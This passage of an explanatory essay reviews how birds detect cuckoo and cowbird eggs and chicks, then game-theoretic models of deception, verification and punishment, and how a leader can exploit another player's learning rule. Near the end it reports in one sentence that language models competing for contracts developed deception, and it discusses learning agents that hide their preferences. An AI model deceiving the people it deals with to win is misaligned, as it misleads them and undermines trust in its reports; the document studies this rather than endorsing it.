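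Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1995), in *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution*, compared these explanations using great reed warblers in central Japan, where cuckoos had arrived within the previous 30 years. The warblers rejected 48 of 78 real cuckoo eggs (62 per cent). When the researchers painted warbler eggs dark brown and put one in each of 33 nests, the birds rejected 31. Nearly every bird could therefore reject an egg, which counts against a simple version of the lag explanation, in which only some birds have inherited a tendency to reject. Many cuckoo eggs survived because they looked enough like the host's. This doesn't rule out lag, since every bird's threshold for rejecting an egg might still be too lenient.

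Whether it is too lenient depends on how much each kind of error harms the host. None of the 11 nests in which warblers accepted a cuckoo egg produced any warbler young. Of 21 nests from which the warblers or the researchers removed the cuckoo egg, 14 did. Losing one egg reduced a successful brood by about one chick, from 3.9 to 3.0. Lotem and colleagues built a model on these outcomes. If *X* is the number of eggs in a clutch and *e* is the chance that a host makes a recognition error, their model implies that rejection pays when

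*p*(1 − *e*)(*X* − 1.035) > (1 − *p*)*e*.

Rejecting suspect eggs is better than accepting them when the host saves more in nests with a cuckoo egg than it loses to false alarms in clean nests. When there is a cuckoo egg, rejection saves the whole clutch except the egg the cuckoo removed and an occasional broken egg. With an average clutch of 4.8 eggs and cuckoo eggs in 15 per cent of nests, roughly the rate at the site, rejection is better unless the host errs at least about 40 per cent of the time. If cuckoos laid in only 3 per cent of nests, an error rate of about 10 per cent would be enough to make acceptance better.

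The warblers seem to err much less than 40 per cent of the time. The researchers used egg losses and desertions in nests where no cuckoo had laid to estimate that the birds mistakenly eject eggs from fewer than 14 per cent of such nests and mistakenly desert fewer than 5 per cent. But the birds that reject eggs are mostly experienced, and the researchers could not measure how often a young bird would err if it tried. The relevant risk of parasitism may also be lower than 15 per cent, because selection acts on the average over many places and years. Cuckoos lay in up to 20 per cent of a host's nests in some parts of Europe, but British records give an overall rate of only 1 to 6 per cent for a host species. An equilibrium is therefore plausible for the warblers, but it depends on young birds' error rate and the long-term average risk of parasitism, neither of which the study could measure.

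The risk of confusing the eggs is a less plausible explanation for why some other hosts accept foreign ones. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* reports that bulbuls apparently tolerate the Jacobin cuckoo's plain white eggs among their own spotted ones. A bulbul could hardly confuse the two, so either bulbuls have not yet evolved a defence or something other than the risk of confusion holds them back. Hosts do sometimes notice a foreign egg and keep it anyway. *Relationships between egg-recognition and egg-ejection in a grasp-ejector species* describes an experiment in which hosts did not eject the foreign egg in nearly 18 per cent of the nests where they touched it.

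The two explanations also differ on what should happen when the parasites leave. If false alarms do significant harm, hosts should stop rejecting eggs. *Oriental reed warblers retain strong egg recognition abilities during the nestling stage* notes that some hosts lose the behaviour quickly, while others keep it for a long time. False alarms probably do little harm to the second group. However, Servedio and Lande, in *Coevolution of an avian host and its brood parasite*, modelled a host and a cuckoo that both evolve, and found a stable equilibrium at which the cuckoo's eggs mimic the host's and the host discriminates only weakly.

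### Learning one's own eggs

Most of the Japanese warblers that accepted cuckoo eggs were mid-season breeders, which are younger on average. Early breeders rejected 27 of 32 real cuckoo eggs, while mid-season breeders rejected only 12 of 37. Lotem and colleagues argue that a young female does better to accept whatever eggs she finds at first, learn how much her own vary, and only then become strict. A female's eggs look similar from one clutch to the next, so learning what they look like is useful. But about a fifth of clutches contained a noticeable mixture of light and dark eggs, and young females laid more of these mixed clutches. A female that took her first egg as the standard might therefore throw out her own third egg.

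To test whether experience mattered, the researchers replaced each egg with a dark brown one soon after the bird laid it. Among early breeders, 18 of 19 still rejected the brown eggs, presumably because they remembered their own from earlier years. Only 10 of 17 mid-season breeders did. But when mid-season breeders had a single brown egg among their own, 12 of 13 rejected it, which suggests they needed to see their own eggs first. The eight mid-season birds that were willing to incubate a brown clutch also accepted one of their own eggs when the researchers put it back, so they had widened the range of eggs they would accept.

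Worse, a host can learn to recognise the wrong eggs as its own and reject the ones it laid, an error called misimprinting. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* (Xu, Servedio and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which researchers replaced the whole first clutch of naive hosts with model eggs, and the birds then rejected their own. Misimprinting is probably rare with eggs, because a cuckoo usually leaves most of the host's clutch in the nest.

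*Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* (Moskát, Bán and Hauber, 2014) describes an experiment on great reed warblers of known age in Hungary. The researchers put a foreign egg in each nest before the female started laying and again when she had laid five eggs. Only one of eight first-time breeders ejected either egg. Four of 11 older birds accepted the first egg and ejected the second, and none did the reverse. This fits the idea that older birds refresh their knowledge of their eggs each time they lay. But older birds have also seen more cuckoos, and the study could not separate the effects of age and experience.

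### Why learning one's chicks can be disastrous

Hosts that throw out a slightly odd egg often feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own. Lotem (1993), in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts*, explained this by considering what a bird can learn from its first nest.

A host that learns to recognise eggs from its first clutch benefits if no cuckoo has laid there, and is harmed little if one has. If the clutch contains only the bird's own eggs, it learns them correctly and can reject cuckoo eggs from then on. If there is a cuckoo egg among them, the bird learns to accept both kinds. It still recognises its own eggs, and although it will accept similar cuckoo eggs in later years, so would a bird that had learned nothing.

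Now suppose the bird learns to recognize its chicks in the same way. If its first nest has no cuckoo, it again learns correctly. But if a cuckoo hatches there, it soon removes the other eggs and chicks, so the parents can learn only from the cuckoo. When they hatch their own brood the next year, they will treat the chicks as intruders, as they will in every later year.

Whether learning helps a host doesn't depend on how rare cuckoos are, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a bird learns from its first brood which chicks to accept, then has *n* more broods. Each clean nest holds 4 chicks, and cuckoos lay in a share *p* of nests. With probability 1 − *p*, the first nest is clean, and the bird later abandons *np* cuckoo chicks, each time saving effort worth *S* chicks. With probability *p*, the first nest contains a cuckoo, and the bird later rejects *n*(1 − *p*) broods of its own. On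 average, learning gains *np*(1 − *p*) × *S* chicks and loses *np*(1 − *p*) × 4, so it helps only if *S* is greater than 4, whatever the value of *p*. By the time a host can recognise a cuckoo chick, its own brood is usually dead. Abandoning the cuckoo saves some weeks of feeding and perhaps leaves time for another nest, but this is unlikely to be worth more than a whole brood.

If the parasite's chicks grow up beside the host's, parents can still learn what their own chicks look like. Lotem's model therefore also explains why chick discrimination is found mostly in host species whose young are raised alongside the parasite's. Stokke, Takasu and colleagues (2007), in *The importance of clutch characteristics and learning for antiparasite adaptations*, reached a similar conclusion about defences against foreign eggs. In their model, learning is generally more useful when hosts raise some of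 their own young despite the parasite and parasitism is moderate.

### Hosts that eject cuckoo chicks

Lotem's argument applies only to hosts that have to learn. Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, objects that many hosts apparently don't, because first-year breeders often reject foreign eggs and a female's age usually doesn't affect whether she rejects them. A host that is born knowing what its own chicks look like can't misimprint. A host might also manage without recognising the chick, by abandoning any nest that contains a single chick, or any chick that needs feeding for longer than usual, although it would then sometimes abandon its own.

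Grim reviews two studies that filmed gerygones, a group of small warblers, picking up living bronze-cuckoo chicks and ejecting them from the nest. In one study, the parents did this almost as soon as the cuckoo hatched, before it could harm their brood, and made no mistakes, though the sample was small. In the other, parents sometimes ejected their own chicks. Acting early changes the calculation above because the host saves its entire brood, which raises *S* to about 4, and its own chicks may still be there to learn from.

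Fan-tailed gerygones usually eject cuckoo chicks within 24 hours of hatching, according to *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system*. Chicks don't develop distinctive begging calls until they are three or four days old, so the parents probably rely on sight. Their own chicks have dense white down, while the cuckoo's is sparser and more bristly. It is unclear whether gerygones learn the difference. Grim thinks it unlikely because the parents see their own chicks so briefly. But the cuckoos in the filmed nests hatched shortly after the host's chicks, so the parents could have learned from their own chicks.

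Grim has another explanation for why some hosts accept cuckoo chicks, which he calls the rarer-enemy effect. Suppose cuckoos lay in 20 per cent of nests and the host throws out 90 per cent of their eggs. Only 2 per cent of nests then contain a cuckoo chick. At the error rates in the first example, rejection helps the host only when more than 3 per cent of nests contain a cuckoo, so a defence against chicks would do more harm than good. A host that defends itself well against eggs may therefore never evolve a defence against chicks, even if it has as much to lose as the life-dinner principle suggests. Gerygones, which reject cuckoo chicks, fit this explanation because they accept cuckoo eggs, which are dark and hard to see in their domed nests.

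### Begging calls learned in the egg

Superb fairy-wrens in Australia can recognise a cuckoo chick without the risk of misimprinting, because the chick does the learning. Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues (2012), in *Embryonic learning of vocal passwords in superb fairy-wrens reveals intruder cuckoo nestlings*, found that mothers call to their eggs, and that after hatching, the chicks include a sound from that call when they beg for food. Parents may abandon a chick that doesn't give this password. The parents know the password whichever chick is in the nest, so a cuckoo can't mislead them by getting rid of their young.

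A cuckoo might still learn the password before it hatches. According to *Forging a New Link*, mothers start calling on day 10 of incubation, which gives their own embryos five days to learn and the cuckoo only two. A cuckoo that laid its egg earlier or learned faster could overcome this defence. The defence is also incomplete, since earlier research mentioned in National Geographic's *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks* found that only 40 per cent of fairy-wrens abandoned a nest with a cuckoo in it.

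The ability to learn in the egg seems to be widespread among birds, so fairy-wrens may not have evolved it in response to cuckoos. Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *Prenatal auditory learning in avian vocal learners and non-learners*, played calls to the embryos of five bird species and measured their heart rates. The embryos' heart rates, including those of quail and penguins, dropped when they first heard the calls. The embryos responded less as the calls were repeated, which is a simple form of learning.

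### How one foreign egg makes a host stricter

A foreign egg is also evidence that parasites are nearby, which is a good reason for a host to reject eggs more readily. Xu and colleagues tested whether American robins in Illinois do this. They put a model egg in each nest, either beige and speckled like a cowbird's or light blue like a robin's. A day later they removed it, if the robin had not already done so, and added a deep blue egg, a type that robins reject about half the time.

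Robins that had first seen a cowbird-like egg rejected the deep blue egg in 18 of 23 nests, against 9 of 20 for controls that had first seen a robin-like egg (*p* = 0.03). The controls' rate of 45 per cent is close to the 42 and 54 per cent that earlier studies found for this type of egg, which suggests that the cowbird-like egg made robins stricter rather than that the robin-like egg made the controls more lenient. However, each robin had its second test only a day later and in the same nest, so the effect may be a short period of alertness that ends before the next clutch.

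*Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger change in grey bushchats, a cuckoo host in south-western China. These birds rejected a blue model egg in only 1 of 18 nests when it was the first foreign egg they saw, but in 6 of 11 nests after they had thrown out a white one. Part of the difference may be because the second group received the blue egg later in incubation, when they had had longer to learn their own eggs. Too few birds accepted the white egg to show whether those birds also became stricter.

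### When hosts learn and parasites evolve

Xu and colleagues also modelled what happens over many generations if a host becomes stricter after ejecting an egg. Each host in the model lays two clutches in its life. The hosts judge eggs by size, which stands for any feature of an egg's appearance, and cowbird eggs do best physiologically at a larger size than host eggs. A host compares the two largest eggs in its nest and throws out the largest with probability

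½ + ½ erf(*x*),

where *x* is proportional to the difference in size between the two eggs minus the host's threshold *b*. The error function, erf, is 0 when *x* is 0, and approaches 1 or −1 as *x* becomes large in either direction. A host therefore ejects the egg half the time when the difference equals its threshold. At *x* = 1 the probability is 92 per cent, and at *x* = −1 it is 8 per cent.

A host that throws out an egg lowers its threshold for the second clutch. The reduction is the size difference multiplied by ε, which measures how strongly the host learns. If the threshold is 3, the difference is 4 and ε is 0.25, the new threshold is 2. The host's offspring inherit its original threshold, not the lowered one, and the original threshold evolves along with the size of both species' eggs.

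In the model, learning strengthened selection on the inherited threshold, even though a host that can become stricter when necessary has less need to start out strict. Stronger learning made large cowbird eggs less likely to survive, so cowbirds evolved smaller eggs that looked more like the host's. Hosts then needed a lower inherited threshold to detect these eggs and evolved to be stricter, so learning intensified the arms race.

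This held only with moderate learning and a moderate number of cowbirds, such as two females for every 100 hosts. Each cowbird in the model lays ten eggs, so a fifth of nests then contain a cowbird egg. With stronger learning, cowbird eggs became smaller than the host's, so the largest egg in the nest was often the host's own, and the host threw it out. Hosts in the model learn from mistaken ejections just as they do from correct ones, so a host that had thrown out its own egg became more likely to do so again. With very strong learning, selection began to favour more lenient inherited thresholds. When cowbirds laid in at least 60 per cent of nests, their eggs evolved to be smaller than the host's however much hosts learned, and more learning made the match worse.

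The cowbirds overshoot because hosts in the model reject only the largest egg. Xu and colleagues expect that real hosts would start rejecting unusually small eggs too, which could keep the two species' eggs similar. Every host in the model also has the same ε, which doesn't evolve. The model therefore predicts how learning affects an arms race, but not whether hosts that learn would replace those that don't.

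### Eggs that are easier to recognise

A host can also reduce its errors by laying eggs that are easier to tell apart from a parasite's. In some species, each female's eggs have their own colour and pattern. A parasite's egg may then resemble the host species' eggs in general but not those of the female whose nest it is in. African cuckoos mimic the eggs of fork-tailed drongos almost perfectly, but simulations in *When perfection isn't enough* predict that drongos reject 93.7 per cent of cuckoo eggs. If all drongo eggs looked alike and all cuckoo eggs looked alike, the predicted rate would be 35.9 per cent.

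Distinct egg types can help hosts detect a cheat more than gradual variation does. Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, studied four hosts of the cuckoo finch in Zambia. One of them, the zitting cisticola, lays eggs of six types, which differ in background colour and in the size and darkness of their markings. When the researchers replaced one egg in a nest with another cisticola's, the birds rejected 51 of 52 eggs that differed in type from their own and accepted 35 of 38 that matched. They threw out one of their own eggs in only one of the 90 tests.

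Dixit and colleagues estimated that zitting cisticolas would accept about 15 per cent of randomly chosen foreign eggs, compared with more than 35 per cent for each of the other three species. They estimated that cisticolas would also reject their own eggs least often, at 11 per cent, though one other species came close. A stricter threshold alone would have reduced the first error but increased the second. Cisticolas can avoid this trade-off because a female's eggs usually all belong to one type, so she can reject every other type with little risk to her own. The four species differ in other ways, but the researchers' simulations support this explanation. Even with the same overall amount of variation, hosts with distinct egg types could make fewer errors of both kinds than hosts whose eggs varied gradually, especially if they rejected only eggs of another type.

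## Does checking for lies drive liars out of a population?

Checking can reduce lying only so far, because it takes time. A client that calls a bidder's past customers rarely rejects an honest bidder by mistake, whereas a bird that inspects its eggs sometimes throws out one of its own. But the calls take time even when every bidder is honest. Clients that check do better than clients that don't while liars are common. As liars become rare, most of the calls are wasted, so clients stop making them and lying becomes profitable again.

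### The Deceiver's Game

*The Triangles of Dishonesty* (Sarkadi and Lewis, 2024) introduced a game with three strategies. Deceivers lead others to false beliefs. Truth-tellers are honest and check nothing. Investigators are honest and use resources to check what others tell them. An agent's payoff is how far ahead of its partner it finishes, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and two agents with the same strategy tie.

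Suppose that fooling a truth-teller adds 0.5 to a player's payoff, checking subtracts 0.25 and deceiving subtracts 0.4. A deceiver then beats a truth-teller by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. A truth-teller beats an investigator by 0.25, because both are honest but only the investigator checks. An investigator beats a deceiver by 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, because the lie fails and deceiving subtracts more than checking does.

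Each strategy therefore beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. If 80 per cent of the population are truth-tellers and the rest are split evenly, deceivers do best, with an average payoff of 0.065. If 80 per cent are deceivers, investigators do best, with 0.095. If 80 per cent are investigators, truth-tellers do best, with 0.19.

The three strategies do equally well when 50 per cent of agents are deceivers, 30 per cent truth-tellers and 20 per cent investigators. A deceiver's gain from truth-tellers (0.1 × 0.3) then equals its loss to investigators (0.15 × 0.2). Under replicator dynamics, a large population circles around this balance point without settling there, and its average mix over a full cycle equals the balance point.

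If *β* is the benefit, *γ* the verification cost and *θ* the deception cost, the shares at the balance point are *γ*/*β* for deceivers, (*θ* − *γ*)/*β* for truth-tellers and (*β* − *θ*)/*β* for investigators. The deceivers' share doesn't depend on the deception cost. The table shows how the shares change as *θ* changes, with *β* and *γ* held fixed.

| Deception cost | Deceivers | Truth-tellers | Investigators |
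|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 0.40 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.45 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The cycle exists only when the deception cost is between 0.25 and 0.5. Below 0.25, the deception cost is lower than the cost of the check that exposes a lie, so deceivers beat both investigators and truth-tellers and take over the population. Above 0.5, the deception cost is greater than what a deceiver gains, even against a truth-teller. Truth-tellers then beat both other strategies, and investigators disappear along with the deceivers.

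Within the range, making it harder to lie only reduces the number of investigators and leaves the average amount of lying unchanged. Lowering the verification cost does reduce lying. If it falls from 0.25 to 0.1, the deceivers' share falls from 50 to 20 per cent.

### Penalties for those who are caught

Punishing liars more severely may not help either, judging by the inspection game, a standard model of law enforcement. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes a population of citizens, who may commit a crime, and a population of inspectors, who may inspect. If an inspector loses 1 point for each inspection and receives 4 for each criminal caught, inspecting breaks even when a quarter of citizens commit crimes, whatever the penalty. If a crime gains the criminal 4 points, a penalty of 5 deters it only when 80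 per cent of inspectors inspect, while a penalty of 40 deters it when 10 per cent do. Crime averages 25 per cent in both cases, because inspectors inspect less as the penalty rises.

Ishikawa and Fontanari found that penalties regain some effect in finite populations, where chance can eliminate a strategy. They simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copied better-scoring peers until only one strategy remained in each group. Crime almost always died out when the penalty was very high. It also died out when the penalty was barely larger than the gain from crime, because so many inspectors inspected that not inspecting could disappear by chance. Penalties in between were the least effective. However, a strategy that disappears in these simulations can never return, whereas real people can start committing crimes or skipping inspections again.

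When inspectors were very scarce, the outcome depended mainly on the initial crime rate. If crime started below the break-even rate, inspectors stopped inspecting, and crime then took over.

The Deceiver's Game differs from the inspection game because an investigator gains whatever the deceiver loses. A penalty should therefore make investigation more attractive and reduce deception. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, added an exposure penalty of size *ε*, so that a deceiver who meets an investigator receives

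(*γ* − *θ*) − *ε*(*γ* − *θ*).

But within the range where the cycle exists, *γ* − *θ* is negative, so subtracting part of it makes the deceiver's loss smaller. With a deception cost of 0.4 and *ε* at 0.8, the deceiver loses only 0.03 instead of 0.15. The balance point moves to 66 per cent deceivers, 8 per cent truth-tellers and 26 per cent investigators.

The simulations by Song and colleagues also moved towards deceivers and investigators and away from truth-tellers. Song and colleagues concluded that exposure penalties alone do not end the cycle. That may be true, but in this range the term they added reduced the penalty for deceivers. If its sign were reversed, the deceiver would lose 0.27, and the deceivers' share at the balance point would fall to 40 per cent.

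### Agents that never change their strategy

Song and colleagues mainly asked whether a developer could reduce deception by adding AI agents that always behave well. They placed 900 agents on a network. Each agent played its neighbours and tended to copy those with higher total payoffs, except for a randomly chosen group that permanently kept one strategy. The deception cost was 0.4, and there was no exposure penalty.

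Committed truth-tellers increased deception among the other agents, while committed investigators reduced it and increased truth-telling. The table gives the largest effect on each network and the share of committed agents that produced it. Each agent has four neighbours on the square lattice, whereas on the scale-free network most agents have few neighbours and a small number have many.

| Network | Committed truth-tellers | Resulting deceivers | Committed investigators | Resulting truth-tellers |
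|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Scale-free | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
| Fully connected | 30% | 70.0% | 20% | 80.0% |

Song and colleagues explain that committed truth-tellers cause harm because they never retaliate or learn, which gives deceivers a permanent supply of victims. The payoffs suggest a second reason, since investigators lose 0.25 to every truth-teller they check. Honest agents that check nothing therefore reward deceivers and drive out the investigators that would expose them.

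In most of these simulations, the effect peaked and then weakened as the share of committed agents increased, and Song and colleagues advise designers to calibrate the number of such agents instead of maximising it. For the fully connected population, this advice probably rests on an artefact of how the effect was measured. Once committed truth-tellers exceed 30 per cent in that population, deceiving earns more than investigating, no matter what the other agents do. Investigators die out, and then every agent that can change becomes a deceiver. Once committed investigators exceed 20 per cent, every agent that can change should end up telling the truth.

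Song and colleagues describe their percentages as shares of the agents that can change, so the peaks should be 100 per cent. The reported peaks are 70 and 80 per cent, which is exactly the share of the whole population left after subtracting the committed agents. If the percentages are shares of the whole population, they must fall as more agents are committed, because fewer are left to change. Adding investigators beyond 20 per cent would then bring no further benefit, but it wouldn't bring deception back.

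This arithmetic doesn't explain the result in the scale-free network, where nine investigators among 900 agents had more effect than a somewhat larger group. Each agent's payoffs there are summed over all its neighbours, so well-connected agents have much higher totals, which might let a small group have a large influence. All these figures assume that investigators never make mistakes and that designers place the committed agents at random.

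### When better detection doesn't help

Agents can also use what they learn about others to decide whom to cooperate with. In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, McNally and Jackson (2013) modelled conditional cooperators, who try to cooperate only with other cooperators, open defectors, and deceivers, who reduce their own payoff to hide that they defect. Suppose that cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5 and raises its partner's by 1.5, that cooperators mistakenly help an open defector 20 per cent of the time, and that a disguise lowers a deceiver's payoff by 0.1. In a population of cooperators, each earns 1. If the disguise works 80 per cent of the time, a deceiver receives help in 84 per cent of its interactions and earns 1.26 − 0.1 = 1.16, so deceivers spread. Once the cooperators are gone, open defectors do better than deceivers because they avoid the 0.1 loss,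 and the deceivers disappear too.

If the disguise works only half the time, a deceiver earns 0.8 and can't invade. Deceivers and cooperators can coexist indefinitely only if deception works less well as it becomes more common, for example because cooperators get practice at spotting it.

McNally and Jackson predicted that species with more kinds of cooperation would show more deception, and found this pattern in 24 primate species (*p* = 0.010 for free-ranging animals). The size of the neocortex, a part of the brain, had no significant effect on deception. However, the records of deception are mostly anecdotes, and researchers who watch cooperative species may be more inclined to see deception.

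In *Costly hide and seek pays*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) studied a similar game and found that deceivers can become more common when disguise reduces their payoff by more. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0. A defector who exploits a cooperator earns 1.3, and the cooperator loses 0.3. Cooperators detect undisguised defectors with some probability and refuse to cooperate with them, but they never detect disguised ones.

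Deceivers can become more common when their disguise lowers their payoff more, if everyone meets everyone and cooperators detect every open defector. Open defectors then earn 0, so deceivers and cooperators must also earn 0 for the three groups' shares to stay constant. Deceivers gain 1.3 from each cooperator they meet, so if the disguise lowers their payoff by 0.1, they earn 0 when 0.1/1.3, or about 8 per cent, of agents are cooperators. Cooperators gain 1 from one another and lose 0.3 to each deceiver, so with cooperators at that share, they earn 0 when 26 per cent of agents are deceivers. The other 67 per cent are open defectors. If the disguise lowers deceivers' payoff by 0.2 instead, the shares of deceivers and cooperators double to 51 and 15 per cent, and the share of open defectors halves.

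The main competitors of deceivers are open defectors, who avoid the cost of disguise. Raising that cost initially hurts deceivers, which helps cooperators, who then displace open defectors. Szolnoki and Perc found the same effect on a square lattice, where cooperators displaced open defectors, open defectors displaced deceivers, and deceivers displaced cooperators. As the cost increased, the deceivers' share rose until open defectors died out, and then fell. Above a cost of about 0.4, only cooperators survived.

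Better detection can reduce cooperation for a similar reason. When the disguise lowers a deceiver's payoff by 0.2, raising the share of open defectors that cooperators detect from 80 to 100 per cent shifts the balance point. Cooperators fall from 19 to 15 per cent of the population and open defectors from 42 to 33 per cent, while deceivers rise from 39 to 51 per cent. On the lattice, with the same payoff reduction, better detection left the number of cooperators almost unchanged. When the temptation to defect was stronger, cooperators could take over the whole population at an intermediate level of detection, but deceivers reappeared when detection improved further.

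This result depends on cooperators getting better at recognising open defectors but never learning to see through a disguise. Szolnoki and Perc note that if cooperators could also expose deceivers, the cost of the disguise would only be a disadvantage. The result is therefore a reason to worry about checks that catch only careless cheats, as when a client looks for late deliveries but never contacts the past customers a bidder claims.

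Some populations settle into honesty or lying instead of cycling between them, depending on how honest they are at the start. *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model* (2026) describes simulations in which agents play tit for tat and their probability of telling the truth evolves. Populations that began with a probability of 0.65 ended as defectors who always lied, while those that began at 0.75 ended as cooperators who always told the truth.

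### Who should check and who should punish

Checking also has to work alongside other forms of enforcement. In *The evolution of deception* (2021), Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues simulated 100 agents that could contribute to a common pool, which the game tripled and divided equally among the participants. Agents could also stay out for a small fixed payoff. Deceivers pretended to contribute, so agents that punished open defectors did not punish them. Interrogators gave up some of their payoff to question others and punished any deceivers they found.

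Without deceivers, agents who individually punished defectors took over almost completely. When deception was possible, only about 20 per cent of agents contributed, and 62 per cent took from the pool without contributing. These free-riders included slightly more open defectors than deceivers, so deception had also weakened the defence against ordinary cheating.

Adding interrogators as a separate group barely helped, whether the punishers acted individually or through a prepaid fund. Cooperation recovered to 77 per cent only when the same agents questioned suspects and individually punished both deceivers and defectors. Combining interrogation with the prepaid fund left just 13 per cent cooperating. Separate roles may fail because deceivers and defectors can each exploit agents who look only for the other.

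Even the successful arrangement worked only if agents always copied a better-scoring strategy. When they copied less reliably, only 28 per cent cooperated. Larger fines reduced the number of deceivers in every version with interrogators, but they increased overall cooperation only when the same agents both questioned and punished. With the prepaid fund, fines began to help only above 800, a thousand times the usual value.

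Sarkadi and colleagues also found that deception took over whenever deceivers were skilled enough, even against agents who did both jobs. This result is almost inevitable in the model, because greater skill reduces both the effort of lying and the risk of exposure, and at maximum skill both are zero. The model leaves open whether interrogators could become more skilled too.

### Paying to be cleverer

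In Heller and Mohlin's model, each agent has preferences, which may differ from its actual payoffs, and a level of cognitive sophistication. Higher levels require more investment. When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, the deceiver knows the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If it fails, or if the two have the same level, each sees the other's preferences and plays a best response given them.

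Heller and Mohlin proved that, in almost all games, a population of such agents can be stable only if its members maximise their combined payoff. If they don't, a mutant can invade by behaving as they do towards everyone else but cooperating fully with its own kind.

Whether cooperation is stable depends on the effective cost of deception. To find it, divide the extra cost of reaching each higher level by that level's chance of deceiving an agent at the lowest level, and take the smallest ratio. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, an agent gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator, so cooperation is stable if the effective cost is above 2. Suppose the second level costs an extra 0.5 and deceives 20 per cent of the time, a ratio of 2.5, and the third costs an extra 0.9 and deceives half the time, a ratio of 1.8. The effective cost is then 1.8, and cooperation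 is unstable because an agent at the third level gains an average of 0.5 × 2 = 1, more than the extra cost of 0.9. If the third level deceived only 40 per cent of the time, the effective cost would be 2.25 and cooperation would be stable.

Agents in the stable population don't need investigators because they automatically see one another's preferences whenever deception fails. If they couldn't, an unsophisticated defector would look the same as a cooperator and could exploit others without the burden of sophistication. Heller and Mohlin cite earlier work showing that which preferences evolve depends on how well agents can observe them. On the other hand, the deceivers in their model are more powerful than most real ones, who seldom know exactly what a target wants and can't make it believe whatever they like. Weaker deception would make cooperation easier to sustain.

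In games of pure conflict, such as rock-paper-scissors, there is no combined payoff to protect, and several levels of sophistication can coexist. Suppose a win adds 1 to a player's payoff, a loss subtracts 1, and the more sophisticated player always wins. Suppose also that sophistication subtracts nothing at the lowest level and a further 0.3 at each level above it. Seven levels can then coexist, with shares of the population that alternate between 10 and 20 per cent. Players at every level average −0.9, because the larger deductions at higher levels offset the extra wins. If all the players had stayed at the lowest level, each would have averaged 0.

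Theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want, is one way to outwit an opponent. It has levels, since an agent can reason about what another believes about it, and so on. *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind* reports an experiment with two learning agents, in which a seller tries to infer a buyer's preferences from the buyer's actions. Buyers that could reason about the seller chose actions that revealed less, and sellers became suspicious and reinterpreted those actions.

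In *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023), Sarkadi let agents with different levels of theory of mind evolve as deceivers or investigators. Investigators had to be one level above the deceivers to dominate them, which gives deceivers a reason to move up too. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024) points out that an agent with a shallower theory of mind can't correctly infer the intentions of a deeper one. It proposes detecting anomalous behaviour, which may protect an agent that can't work out what its opponent is planning. But like a bird judging whether an egg is its own, such an agent needs a threshold for what it accepts and will sometimes reject an honest partner.

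### Doing well or doing better than others

According to Song and colleagues, Sarkadi and Lewis found that deception is evolutionarily stable only when agents want to do better than others, and not when they care solely about their own payoffs. For example, suppose a lie would leave the liar 0.1 worse off and the victim 0.5 worse off. An agent that cares only about its own payoff would tell the truth, but one that wants to do better than others would lie, because it would end up 0.4 further ahead of the victim.

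*The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (2019) found that when the only possible lies were spiteful ones, which harm both sides, senders quickly learned to tell the truth and receivers to believe them. But when lies benefited the sender at the receiver's expense, most senders lied and most receivers disbelieved them. We can therefore expect agents that care only about their own payoffs to give up spiteful lies, but not necessarily profitable ones, even if most receivers disbelieve them.

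Selection itself can favour spite when there are few competitors, as Heller and Mohlin note, citing earlier work on finite populations. With two bidders, the liar in the example above loses 0.1 and its only rival loses 0.5, so the liar ends up 0.4 further ahead. With 1,001 bidders, harming one rival by 0.5 lowers the rivals' average payoff by only 0.0005, while the liar still loses 0.1. Relative payoff should therefore matter most in small markets and in contests where only the top scorer wins. Bidding for a contract is such a contest, and Ying and colleagues found that deception emerged among language models competing for contracts.

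Song and colleagues' game suggests that deceivers who are willing to harm themselves to harm others can be deterred, although the paper concludes that this is probably impossible. The game already uses relative payoffs, yet truth-tellers take over once deceiving lowers the deceiver's payoff by more than 0.5. Deterring a spiteful liar takes a larger penalty than deterring one who seeks only profit, because the penalty has to cancel the liar's lead over others. In the example with two bidders, any expected penalty above 0.4 would be enough.

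## Which learning rules can an opponent steer, and which cannot be steered?

A bidder that builds a reputation on small jobs to exploit it on a large one is taking advantage of how its client learns. Game theorists study this problem with two players who repeat the same game many times. One, the learner, follows a fixed rule that picks its next action based on what has happened so far. The other, the leader, knows this rule and chooses its moves to earn as much as possible over the whole series. Against some widely used rules, the leader can earn far more by changing its play at the right moment than by sticking to any single strategy.

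### Regret, swap regret and the Stackelberg value

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) constructed a game in which the leader chooses Up or Down and the learner has three actions. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, and 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| Payoffs (leader, learner) | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
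| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

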